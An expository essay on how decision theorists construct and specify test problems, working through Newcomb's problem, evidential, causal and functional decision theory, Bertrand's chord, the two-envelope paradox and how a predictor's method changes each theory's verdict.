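# How decision theorists construct and choose test problems

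## What a decision problem is and why theorists invent them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things the agent does not know. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually one person. Most decision theorists accept some version of the rule that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected value, but they disagree about how to calculate that value. In daily life, the rival calculations nearly always favour the same option, so theorists invent problems in which they favour different ones. The best known, Newcomb's problem, involves two boxes, a million dollars and a being who forecasts what people will choose.

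A *decision problem* is a description of an agent's options, what may be true of the world, what the agent believes, and how good each result would be. A *decision procedure* is a rule that takes such a description and returns the option to choose. A *test problem* is a decision problem that someone made up to compare procedures.

### A year on a boat

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma works through the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The agent's options are to live on the boat or stay in her home town. In the simplest version, the only unknown that matters is whether the boat is seaworthy. Theorists call the possible answers *states*. The states must cover every possibility, and no two can be true at once. An option and a state together determine an *outcome*.

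| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | A year aboard, no storm damage: 200 | A year aboard, storm damage: 20 |
| Stay at home | Life as usual: 100 | Life as usual: 100 |

The number in each cell is the outcome's *utility*, a measure of how good the outcome is to the agent. The usual way to set these numbers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer the agent lotteries. If the worst outcome is set at 20 and the best at 200, the theorist looks for the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as good as life as usual. If life as usual has a utility of 100, that lottery gives her a 4/9 chance of the undamaged boat, since 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every number or adding 50 to all of them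 doesn't change the ranking of the options.

The agent also has a *credence* in each state, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Thoma sets each credence at 50%. The *expected value* of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the credence in its column. (Many authors call this expected utility.) Living on the boat has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and staying at home has 100, so the agent should go. Neither possible outcome on the boat has a utility of 110; the figure only ranks the gamble against the alternative. It also depends on her credences. If her credence that the boat is sound were 40%, the expected value of living on it would drop to 92, and she should stay at home.

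### Evidence and causes

That calculation used one credence in seaworthiness for the whole column, which is safe only if the choice has no bearing on the state. Thoma points out that this assumption could fail in the boat example, because living aboard might make the boat more likely to be seaworthy. Suppose the agent's overall credence that the boat is seaworthy is 40%, but 50% on the supposition that she moves in and looks after it. She stays at home if she uses the first figure and goes to sea if she uses the second, which is the one she should use.

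A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same mistake more obviously. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. This is an argument from *dominance*. One option dominates another when it is better in every state. The argument fails because studying raises the chance of passing.

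A procedure therefore needs credences that can differ from row to row. One candidate is the ordinary conditional probability. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, returns the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum is over the states S, where u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A, defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A) when P(A) is not zero. Jeffrey thought of V as news value, a measure of how glad the agent would be to learn that she had done A.

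An act can be evidence of something without influencing it, though. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought Newcomb's problem into print, illustrated this with a man who knows that one of two people is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. But academics in his position probably carry the gene, so he takes up baseball to make it likely that the other man is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" in a reply to readers, which Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974. The man has his conditional probabilities right, since his choice of career is evidence about his parentage, but that choice doesn't change who his father is.

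*Causal decision theory* (CDT) returns the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It keeps the shape of the sum and replaces the conditional probability. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, have the agent ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. Their formula accordingly uses her credence in a conditional statement, "if I were to do A, S would hold", written A > S:

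U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

David Lewis reached the same place without the conditionals. He divided the possibilities into what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She then weights by her plain credence in each one:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

When the options have no causal influence on the states, both versions reduce to the calculation from the boat table, with one credence per column. On that calculation, the would-be academic's preferred career is better whoever his father is, so he chooses it.

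A third procedure, *functional decision theory* (FDT), is much newer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) start from the idea that an agent's decision is the output of a procedure, and that the same procedure may run in more than one place or be part of someone else's accurate model of the agent. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or accurately predicted. Against a twin who reasons exactly as she does, she assumes the twin will reach the same conclusion she does. A gene does not run or model her reasoning, so she agrees with CDT on the choice of career.

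### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, one open and one closed. She can see $1,000 in the open box. The closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted she would take only that box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. The agent knows all this, and nobody will change the contents of the boxes now.

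| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% figure was added later for convenience. Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick gave no percentage and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. He also made both boxes opaque. Treating each dollar as one unit of utility is another simplification, which lets us do the arithmetic directly from the table.

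EDT weights each cell by the credence in that forecast given the choice. If the agent takes one box, the forecast was almost certainly "one box":

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT returns one-boxing, by a margin of $979,000.

For CDT the forecast lies in the past and the choice cannot alter it. Let p be the agent's credence that the closed box is full. The same p applies to both rows:

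U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so the agent does not need to know p. This is the dominance argument again, this time in a setting where the choice has no causal influence on the state.

FDT, like EDT, recommends one-boxing here. The predictor has in effect already run the agent's reasoning, so the agent compares a world where that reasoning leads to one-boxing and the closed box is 99% likely to be full with a world where it leads to two-boxing and the box is 99% likely to be empty.

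Redrawing the table does not settle the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, because they differ over which probabilities to use. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it with "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken" as the two states. The row for one box then reads $1,000,000 and $0, the row for two boxes reads $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither option dominates. If the first column has a probability of 99% in both rows, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. But a causal decision theorist will not put 99% there for both rows, because the agent's own act helps to determine which column she is in. If the closed box is full, taking it alone makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it mistaken. So if p is her credence that the closed box is full, her credence that the prediction would be correct is p if she were to take one box and 1 − p if she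 were to take two. With these probabilities, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in expectation. Both theories therefore give the same answers as they did on the original table, with causal decision theory recommending two boxes and evidential decision theory recommending one.

The conflict between EDT and CDT doesn't require a highly accurate predictor. At 90% accuracy, Schmidtz and Wright calculate an expected payoff of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column in *Scientific American* had worked out that the break-even accuracy is 50.05%, hardly better than a coin toss. At any accuracy above that, EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT still recommends taking two.

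### What the example is for

Yudkowsky and Soares state that all three procedures agree when the things that correlate with the agent's action are exactly the things it causes. Most ordinary choices come close enough to meeting this condition. Studying helps a student pass, for example, which is why it is good evidence that he will. Comparing EDT and CDT on a thousand such choices would not show a theorist which is better. She needs a case in which the agent's act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. Newcomb's problem is such a case, with large sums at stake and a simple setup.

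Theorists use a decision problem in three steps, each of which can go wrong. They describe the problem, work out which choice each decision procedure leads to, and then judge those choices, usually by asking which choice a rational agent would make or which kind of agent ends up better off.

Readers' letters to *Scientific American* about Newcomb's problem show how its description can cause trouble. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the problem. Thirteen held that its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and another four argued that assuming such a predictor leads to a contradiction. Five proposed to cheat. One reader, whose solution Nozick called "creative," would offer, before choosing, to sell a bystander the contents of whatever he was about to take for $10,000. The story as told doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't explain how the predictor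 manages to be right so often, which is a more important omission than it first appears.

Deriving the verdicts also takes care, because "EDT" and "CDT" are names for families of rules. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the claim that EDT one-boxes does not hold for an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes. Her credence in one-boxing is zero, so the conditional probability in the formula is undefined. They also mention versions of EDT, due to Ellery Eells and to Jeffrey himself, that two-box, so a result against one version of a theory may not apply to the others.

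Of those 148 correspondents, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. People who write to a magazine are a self-selected group, so the ratio means little, but the split shows that the "right" answer is not obvious. Each camp can also explain why it thinks the other is wrong. One-boxers point to their winnings. Lewis reported this taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich* and was unmoved, arguing that an agent who took one box would have had a thousand dollars more if she had taken both. Two-boxers often add that the problem rewards irrationality, which raises the question of whether it is a fair test.

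Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, and the example of the man choosing a career was part of his argument. But he warned against settling a hard problem by producing a similar one with an obvious answer, because whatever makes one harder than the other might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from the easy problem therefore has to explain why the other is harder, and the explanation must not itself be a reason to decide them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is such a reason here, because a predictor models how the agent decides and a gene does not.

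## What a complete specification contains

A test problem is *well-posed* when it is consistent and has enough detail for each procedure being compared to return a verdict. The readers who told *Scientific American* that Newcomb's problem was impossible thought it was inconsistent, while the reader who planned to sell the contents of the boxes to a bystander had found a missing detail. Decision theorists borrowed the term from mathematics, where it has a stricter meaning that only partly suits decision problems.

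### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard worked on the equations that physicists use for waves and electric charge. Such an equation usually has many solutions, and physicists single one out by adding data, such as its values at the edge of a region. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), delivered in New York in 1911, Hadamard asked which data would make the problem "correctly set". He answered by analogy with algebra, where a problem normally needs as many conditions as unknowns. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 have one solution, x = 6 and y = 4. If the second equation is instead 2x + 2y = 20, it only repeats the first, and there are infinitely many solutions. If it is 2x + 2y = 21, it contradicts the first, and there are none.

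The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Ill-posed problems*, lists the three conditions mathematicians now use: a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. It credits the concept to work Hadamard published in 1923, but the lectures already contain his reason for the third condition. He argued that a calculation whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error" has no meaning in applications. According to the encyclopedia, this is too strict as a general rule, since many useful problems violate the condition and mathematicians have developed methods to handle them.

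The first condition applies directly to decision problems, because a procedure can't be tested on a case where it gives no verdict. For instance, if someone offers to pay an agent any finite sum she names, no option is best, since she could always have named more. The second condition applies in a weaker form. Each procedure should assign one value to each option, but two options may tie, and different procedures may rank different options highest.

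Expected values change smoothly with an agent's credences, but the recommended choice can change abruptly. In Thoma's boat example, the expected value of going to sea rises with the agent's credence that the boat is sound, from 99.2 at a credence of 44% to 101 at 45%. Staying at home is worth 100, so the advice changes from staying to going somewhere between those two credences. This abrupt change doesn't make the problem defective. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics similarly distinguishes finding the lowest value of a quantity from finding where that value occurs, which can be unstable even when the value itself is stable.

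The values can also be unstable when an agent is nearly certain what she will do. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem her credence that she will take one box is one in a million, and 99% of that millionth is on the closed box being full. EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If 98% of that millionth moves from "full" to "empty", less than a millionth of her total credence has changed, but the value of one-boxing falls to $10,000 and EDT now recommends two-boxing. An author can avoid this by stating the conditional credences directly, as the usual version of Newcomb's problem does with its 99%.

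### Bertrand's chord

The best-known argument about what makes a problem well-posed concerns probability. In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side if it passes within half a radius of the centre. If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If the ends of the chord are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, it is 1/3. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed ("mal posée").

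The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, disagreed. He pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle, and he treated what the question leaves out as information. Bertrand did not give the circle's size or position, so if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on either. That rules out 1/3, because if the straws make chords whose ends are spread evenly around one circle, the chords they make in a smaller circle inside it won't have evenly spread ends. It also rules out 1/4, because if the chords' midpoints are spread evenly over one circle, the midpoints of the chords the same straws make in a circle slightly to one side won't be. Only 1/2 is left. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of the 128 chords closely fitted his prediction.

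In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel replies that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question, which was about random choice in general, with a narrower one. Decision theorists can use Shackel's distinction between two faults, both called "ill-posed", without settling that dispute. The first is a definite question with no unique answer, such as solving x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20 for x and y. The second is a question too vague or incomplete to determine what is being asked. Adding detail can repair an incomplete question, but a definite question with no unique answer can only be replaced by a different one.

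Jaynes also gives a useful guideline, that a problem statement should include anything that common sense suggests might affect the result. Bertrand, for example, could leave out the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay. Jaynes admitted that the guideline is hard to apply, and he thought it a major weakness of statistical practice that nobody seemed to know how to judge whether a problem was well-posed. He thought some problems may even be overdetermined, because the unstated details impose more requirements than any single answer can meet.

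### Two formal standards

Two definitions from outside philosophy say exactly what a decision problem has to contain. The first is for experimenters who want to claim that people decide badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, require four things:

- a *state space*, which lists the possible values θ of whatever the participant is uncertain about
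- a *joint distribution* π(v, θ), which gives the probability of each combination of a signal v and a state θ, where the signal is the information shown to the participant
- an *action space*, which lists the available responses a
- a *scoring rule* S(a, θ), which says how good each response is in each state

A rational agent who sees signal v calculates the probability of each state θ given that signal, q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), where the sum runs over all states θ′. She then picks the response a with the highest expected score, Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ). The decision problem is well-defined if an agent who took in the information perfectly could find this best response. Most of the published experiments that Hullman and colleagues surveyed did not meet this standard.

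In one of their example studies, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. A participant who takes one on a day that turns out dry has not necessarily made a mistake. The experimenter should judge the choice by the forecast and a scoring rule the participant knew about.

Leaving out a single item can make it impossible to tell which choice is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that the forecaster predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry days. Carrying an umbrella scores 7 whether or not it rains. Going without scores 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The forecast is for rain. In a town where 20% of days are wet, the probability of rain is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. Going without an umbrella has an expected score of about 3.3, so the participant should take one. In a town where only 2% of days are wet, the same forecast makes the probability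 of rain about 14%. Going without then has an expected score of about 8.6 and is the better choice. If the experimenter doesn't say how often it rains, neither choice can be called a mistake.

The second standard comes from research on software that helps people make decisions. An *influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem as boxes and circles joined by arrows. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, use one for an airline that has had a report of smoke from an engine. A rectangle represents the decision whether to replace the engine or try to repair it on the plane. Circles represent uncertainties, such as the type of fault and whether the plane will be ready for its next flight. A final node holds the utilities, which balance the cost of the work against the cost of a delay. An arrow into a circle means that the circle's probabilities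 depend on whatever the arrow comes from. Whether the plane is ready depends on the fault and on the airline's decision, so that circle has an arrow from each.

The diagram is completely specified when it meets these conditions:

- the arrows never form a loop
- the decisions come in a definite order
- every node has a definite list of possible values
- every circle has a probability distribution for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it
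- every outcome has a utility

The author also has to say what the agent will have observed before each decision. In the engine case, the airline knows about the smoke before it chooses. If the probabilities depended on each other in a loop, there would be nowhere to start the calculation, because each one would depend on another that the airline had not yet worked out.

### Why a dispute between procedures needs a different standard

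Both standards are meant to identify one correct choice, so each depends on a method for finding it. Decision theorists disagree about which method is right for Newcomb's problem, so anyone writing the problem in either format has to choose a method first.

Hullman and colleagues define a joint distribution over signals and states, which leaves out the participant's action. This works for a weather forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. In Newcomb's problem, the natural states are "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty". The agent gets no signal about which is true, so the distribution reduces to the probability that the box is full, and two-boxing dominates. If the author instead uses the states from Schmidtz and Wright's redrawn table, with a 99% probability that the predictor is correct, the best response is to take one box. The same definition therefore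 gives either the causal or the evidential theorist's answer, depending on how the author describes the states.

An influence diagram allows the probabilities to depend on the action, but the author faces the same difficulty in deciding where to draw the arrows. If an arrow runs from the agent's choice to the forecast, the 99% figures go into the forecast's distribution and one-boxing has the higher expected utility, whereas two-boxing does if there is no arrow. Either diagram can meet all the conditions that Wellman and colleagues set. A causal decision theorist will object to the arrow because the choice doesn't affect the forecast, while an evidential decision theorist will object to leaving it out because the diagram then omits something the agent knows. The engine case raises neither objection, because the repair is evidence about whether the plane will be ready only through its effects.

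A test problem needs enough information for each procedure to reach a verdict by its own method. The verdicts need not agree, since the problem may be intended to show that they differ. Whether a problem is well-posed can depend on which procedures the theorist is comparing.

In a slight variant of Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes both boxes must pay a $2,000 fine if the closed box is full.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
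|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $999,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs and the 99% accuracy figure are enough to work out what EDT recommends. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $999,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,980. Neither option is now better in both columns, so CDT's recommendation depends on p, the agent's credence that the box is full. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 − $2,000p, which is positive only when p is below 50%. The accuracy figure does not determine p, which also depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box. CDT recommends one box if she thinks this more likely than not, and two if she thinks it less likely than not. A specification meant for comparing EDT with CDT is therefore incomplete until it states how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box.

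The original version also leaves out p, but CDT's verdict there doesn't depend on it. Leaving out p would make the problem incomplete by the standard for influence diagrams, but p doesn't affect the comparison.

An FDT agent also has to know whether the forecast came from a model of her reasoning or from an outward sign, such as a gene. The table and the 99% figure could be the same either way, but she would take one box in the first case and both in the second.

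Theorists can also tell a real disagreement from an incomplete story by filling in the missing details in several ways and checking whether a given procedure's verdict changes. If it does, the author has left out something that matters to that procedure. If EDT recommends taking one box in every version and CDT recommends taking two, more detail of the same kind won't reconcile them. Shackel makes a related point about Bertrand's paradox, that someone who asks for the way to the riverbank has asked one question even if there are several routes.

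### The checklist

For the three procedures here, a complete specification has to settle six things.

| Item | What the author has to settle |
|---|---|
| Options | Everything the agent can do, with all other moves ruled out |
| Conditional credences | How likely she thinks each state is, given each option |
| Causal relations | What her choice can influence, and her credences about this where they affect the verdict; for FDT, also what runs or models her decision procedure |
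| Knowledge | What she has observed, and what she believes about the setup when she chooses |
| Payoffs | The utility of every combination of option and state |
| Joint consistency | That all of the above can be true together |

*Options.* In *What is a Decision Problem?*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs observe that scholarly articles tend to start with "given a set A of alternatives", but in practice an adviser and a client construct the set together, often revising it several times. In one of their examples, Ahmed passes a flower shop on his way to meet his new girlfriend and suspects that it might be her birthday. Buying flowers and not buying them both look risky, so he should consider finding out first. An adviser should welcome this extra option, but in a test problem it can ruin the comparison. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who could find out what was in the closed box before choosing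 would be facing a different problem. Decision theorists therefore stipulate that the agent can do only the things listed, which also rules out selling the box's contents to a bystander.

A complete specification states what the agent believes about the setup, because decision theories use those beliefs to evaluate her options. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate, but the agent believes it tosses a coin. For her, one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. A description that gives the predictor's accuracy without saying that the agent knows it therefore leaves EDT's recommendation open.

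*Payoffs.* A complete specification gives a payoff for every outcome, including those that almost never happen. The dominance argument for two-boxing depends on the $1,001,000 cell, even though an evidential decision theorist gives that outcome only a 1% chance if the agent takes both boxes. Without that cell, a causal decision theorist could not compare taking both boxes with taking one when the million is there.

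*Joint consistency.* Details that are harmless separately can conflict when combined. Suppose an author says that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent thinks there is a 10% chance she will take one box and a 50% chance the closed box is full. The first two figures require the third to be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%, so no agent with coherent credences fits the description. The author has to drop one of the three figures.

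### A failure: the two envelopes

Someone puts money into two identical envelopes, with twice as much in one as in the other. An agent picks one at random. Before opening it, she may swap it for the other. Should she swap?

A simple argument favors swapping. Call the amount in her envelope A. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2, and each seems to have a 50% chance. On average it holds 0.5 × 2A + 0.5 × A/2 = 1.25A, so swapping seems to gain her 25%. But the same argument would then favor swapping back, and the two envelopes were interchangeable to begin with. Her choice neither affects the contents nor gives her evidence about them, so EDT, CDT and FDT all do the same calculation.

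The story leaves out how likely the various amounts are. Suppose the smaller amount is equally likely to be $1, $2, $4 or $8. The envelopes then hold $1 and $2, $2 and $4, $4 and $8, or $8 and $16, and the agent is equally likely to have picked either envelope. The table shows her average gain from swapping for each amount her envelope might hold.

| Amount in her envelope | Probability | Other envelope | Average gain from swapping | Probability × gain |
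|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | $2 | +$1 | +$0.125 |
| $2 | 1/4 | $1 or $4 | +$0.50 | +$0.125 |
| $4 | 1/4 | $2 or $8 | +$1 | +$0.25 |
| $8 | 1/4 | $4 or $16 | +$2 | +$0.50 |
| $16 | 1/8 | $8 | −$8 | −$1 |

The last column adds up to zero, so an agent who swaps without looking gains nothing on average. The argument for swapping is right about $2, $4 and $8, where the other envelope is equally likely to hold half or double, but wrong about $16, where the loss cancels all the gains. The author also has to say whether the agent can look before deciding, because if she can, she should keep $16 and swap anything else, which leaves her $1 better off on average than if she never swapped.

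The 50% figure can't be right for every amount. If it were, $1 and $2 would be as likely a pair as $2 and $4, which would be as likely as $4 and $8, and so on without end in both directions. But infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1, because their total is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is more than zero. The simple argument therefore relies on credences that no coherent agent could have.

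How the money got into the envelopes also matters. In a variant known as the Ali Baba problem, one envelope still holds twice as much as the other, but someone fills the agent's envelope first and then tosses a coin to decide whether to put half or double that amount in the second. If the agent knows this, the 50% figure is correct for every amount, and she should swap.

Even a full set of credences doesn't guarantee a verdict. Suppose that in the original setup the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on, with the amount doubling and the probability falling by a third each time. These probabilities add up to 1. If the agent finds $1, the other envelope must hold $2. If she finds any larger amount, the other envelope holds half as much with probability 3/5 and twice as much with probability 2/5, so on average it holds 10% more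 than she found. Whatever she finds, then, she expects to gain by swapping, even though the envelopes are interchangeable before she looks.

The average amount in each envelope is infinite, because the possible smaller amounts contribute 1/3, 4/9, 16/27 and so on to the average, each larger than the last. For an agent who has not looked, the expected gain from swapping is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the formulas for expected value don't determine whether to swap. An author can avoid this by setting a maximum amount. The expected gains and losses from swapping without looking then cancel exactly, whatever the maximum is.

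## What has to be said about a predictor

The two-envelope story failed because its author left out how likely the various amounts were. Stories about predictors often leave out similar information. Saying that a predictor is "99% accurate" isn't enough to determine what EDT recommends, because it recommends one box for some such predictors and two for others.

### Accuracy and conditional probability

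Suppose 1,000 people have played Newcomb's game and 990 of them took both boxes. The predictor studied none of them and forecast "two boxes" every time, so it was 99% accurate. The ten players who took only the closed box all found it empty. Anyone who relies on this record should expect nothing from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so EDT recommends taking both.

EDT needs a separate figure for each option. Let a be the probability that the predictor forecast one box, given that the agent takes one, and let b be the probability that it forecast two boxes, given that she takes two. To get the overall accuracy, weight each figure by the share of players who make that choice:

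accuracy = (share taking one box) × a + (share taking two boxes) × b

Let a be the predictor's accuracy for players who take one box, and b its accuracy for players who take two. A predictor that always forecasts two boxes has a = 0 and b = 1. If 1% of players take one box, its overall accuracy is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. In the usual version of the problem, a and b are both 0.99, which also gives an overall accuracy of 99%.

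With Newcomb's payoffs, the expected values are:

V(one box) = a × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − b) × $1,001,000 + b × $1,000 = (1 − b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher value when a + b is greater than 1.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, its accuracy has to be above 50.05%, the break-even figure that Gardner's readers found. If its accuracy differs between the choices, it can be far less accurate overall and one-boxing can still have the higher value. For example, if it recognises 99% of two-boxers but only 2% of one-boxers, one-boxing is worth $20,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT takes one box. In a population where 99% of people take one box, this predictor is right only about 3% of the time.

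The threshold also depends on the prizes. With $500,000 in the open box, a + b has to exceed 1.5, so a predictor that is equally accurate for both choices must be right more than 75% of the time.

The philosopher Isaac Levi drew attention to these missing conditional probabilities in *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978), an essay he first published in 1975. He argued that someone who says only that the predictor is very reliable has described many problems at once. Expected value favours one box in some of them and two in others.

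Readers can also easily mistake the probability of a choice given the forecast for the probability of the forecast given the choice. A predictor might forecast "one box" for only 100 of its 100 million players. If 99 of those 100 take one box, and 99% of the other players take two, the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever forecast it makes. But about a million people took one box after it forecast two, and they got nothing. Only 99 one-boxers won $1 million. One-boxers therefore averaged about $99 and two-boxers just over $1,000, so EDT again recommends taking both boxes.

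Even the right conditional frequencies describe other people, so the agent has to decide how far they apply to her. That depends on what she thinks the predictor knows. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) considers a predictor that has all the agent's data and more. One-boxing is best if she expects the extra data to remove nearly all the predictor's uncertainty about her choice, and two-boxing is best if she expects the data to remove too little.

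### The same record from different methods

In one version of the story in *Scientific American*, the predictor was a graduate student from another planet who measured players' brains to test a theory of human psychology. Most authors say less about the predictor, which the philosopher John Pollock thought was a serious omission. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), he argued that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking two are both incomplete, and that asking how the predictor makes its forecast leads to a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT.

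A predictor that ignores the player's thinking is the simplest illustration of why the method of prediction matters. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes an example from the philosopher William MacAskill in which Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose half the players are Scottish and half English, 99% of the Scots take one box, and 99% of the English take both. A predictor that checks only nationality is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, as in the usual version of the problem.

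What EDT recommends now depends on whether the agent knows her own nationality. If she was adopted as a baby and doesn't know it, taking one box is strong evidence that she is Scottish and that the closed box is full. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as before. If she knows she is Scottish, she knows that the predictor forecast one box, whichever choice she makes. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000, and EDT recommends it. If she knows she is English, she knows that the closed box is empty, so she should take both boxes for the $1,000.

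FDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not she knows, because checking her nationality, like checking for a gene, doesn't model her reasoning. MacAskill objected that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. The *Defense* replies that FDT gives the right answer in both cases, whatever its original motivation. Theorists building a test don't have to settle this argument, as long as they say how the predictor works.

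At the other extreme, the predictor runs a faithful copy of the agent's reasoning. FDT and EDT then recommend one box. CDT normally recommends two, but it can recommend one if the copy is so detailed that it has the same experiences as the agent, because she may then be unable to tell which of them she is. Let s be her credence that she is the copy, and suppose she cares only about what the real agent wins. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is the real agent, taking both gains her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box when s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means when s is above about 0.1%. An author who wants CDT to recommend both boxes has to say that the agent knows she is not the copy.

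A predictor that reads character falls between these extremes. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, a process that takes time and has to fit with the rest of the player's psychology. They hold that this psychology is a common cause of the choice and the forecast, so the standard argument for taking two boxes is mistaken. But EDT can also recommend taking both boxes under the same structure. If the agent can observe in herself the inclination that the predictor detected, her choice may give her no further evidence about the forecast, just as the Scottish player's choice provides none. This is the "tickle" defence of EDT. Critics have used models of deliberation to argue against it, but Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it works for an adequate model of how a rational agent deliberates.

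| How the predictor forecasts | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a faithful copy, and the agent knows she is not the copy | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Checks nationality, and the agent doesn't know hers | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Checks nationality, and the agent knows hers | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Reads character from traits the agent can't observe in herself | One box | Two boxes | Depends on whether the reading models her reasoning |
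| Reads character from traits the agent has already observed | Two boxes, if her choice is no further evidence | Two boxes | Depends on whether the reading models her reasoning |

Another of MacAskill's objections concerns FDT's uncertain entries. He imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point a tiny change should make FDT switch from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. The *Defense* answers that what matters is whether the forecast and the decision depend on the same function, not how much the process resembles an agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay that proposes a more practical version of FDT, accepts that sudden switches occur and finds more than one. Its agent takes two boxes against the nationality predictor, usually takes two against a shrewd human who goes by gut feeling, and takes one against a simulator.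 If the agent becomes clever enough to detect whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. The simulator then no longer predicts her accurately, however good its record with other people.

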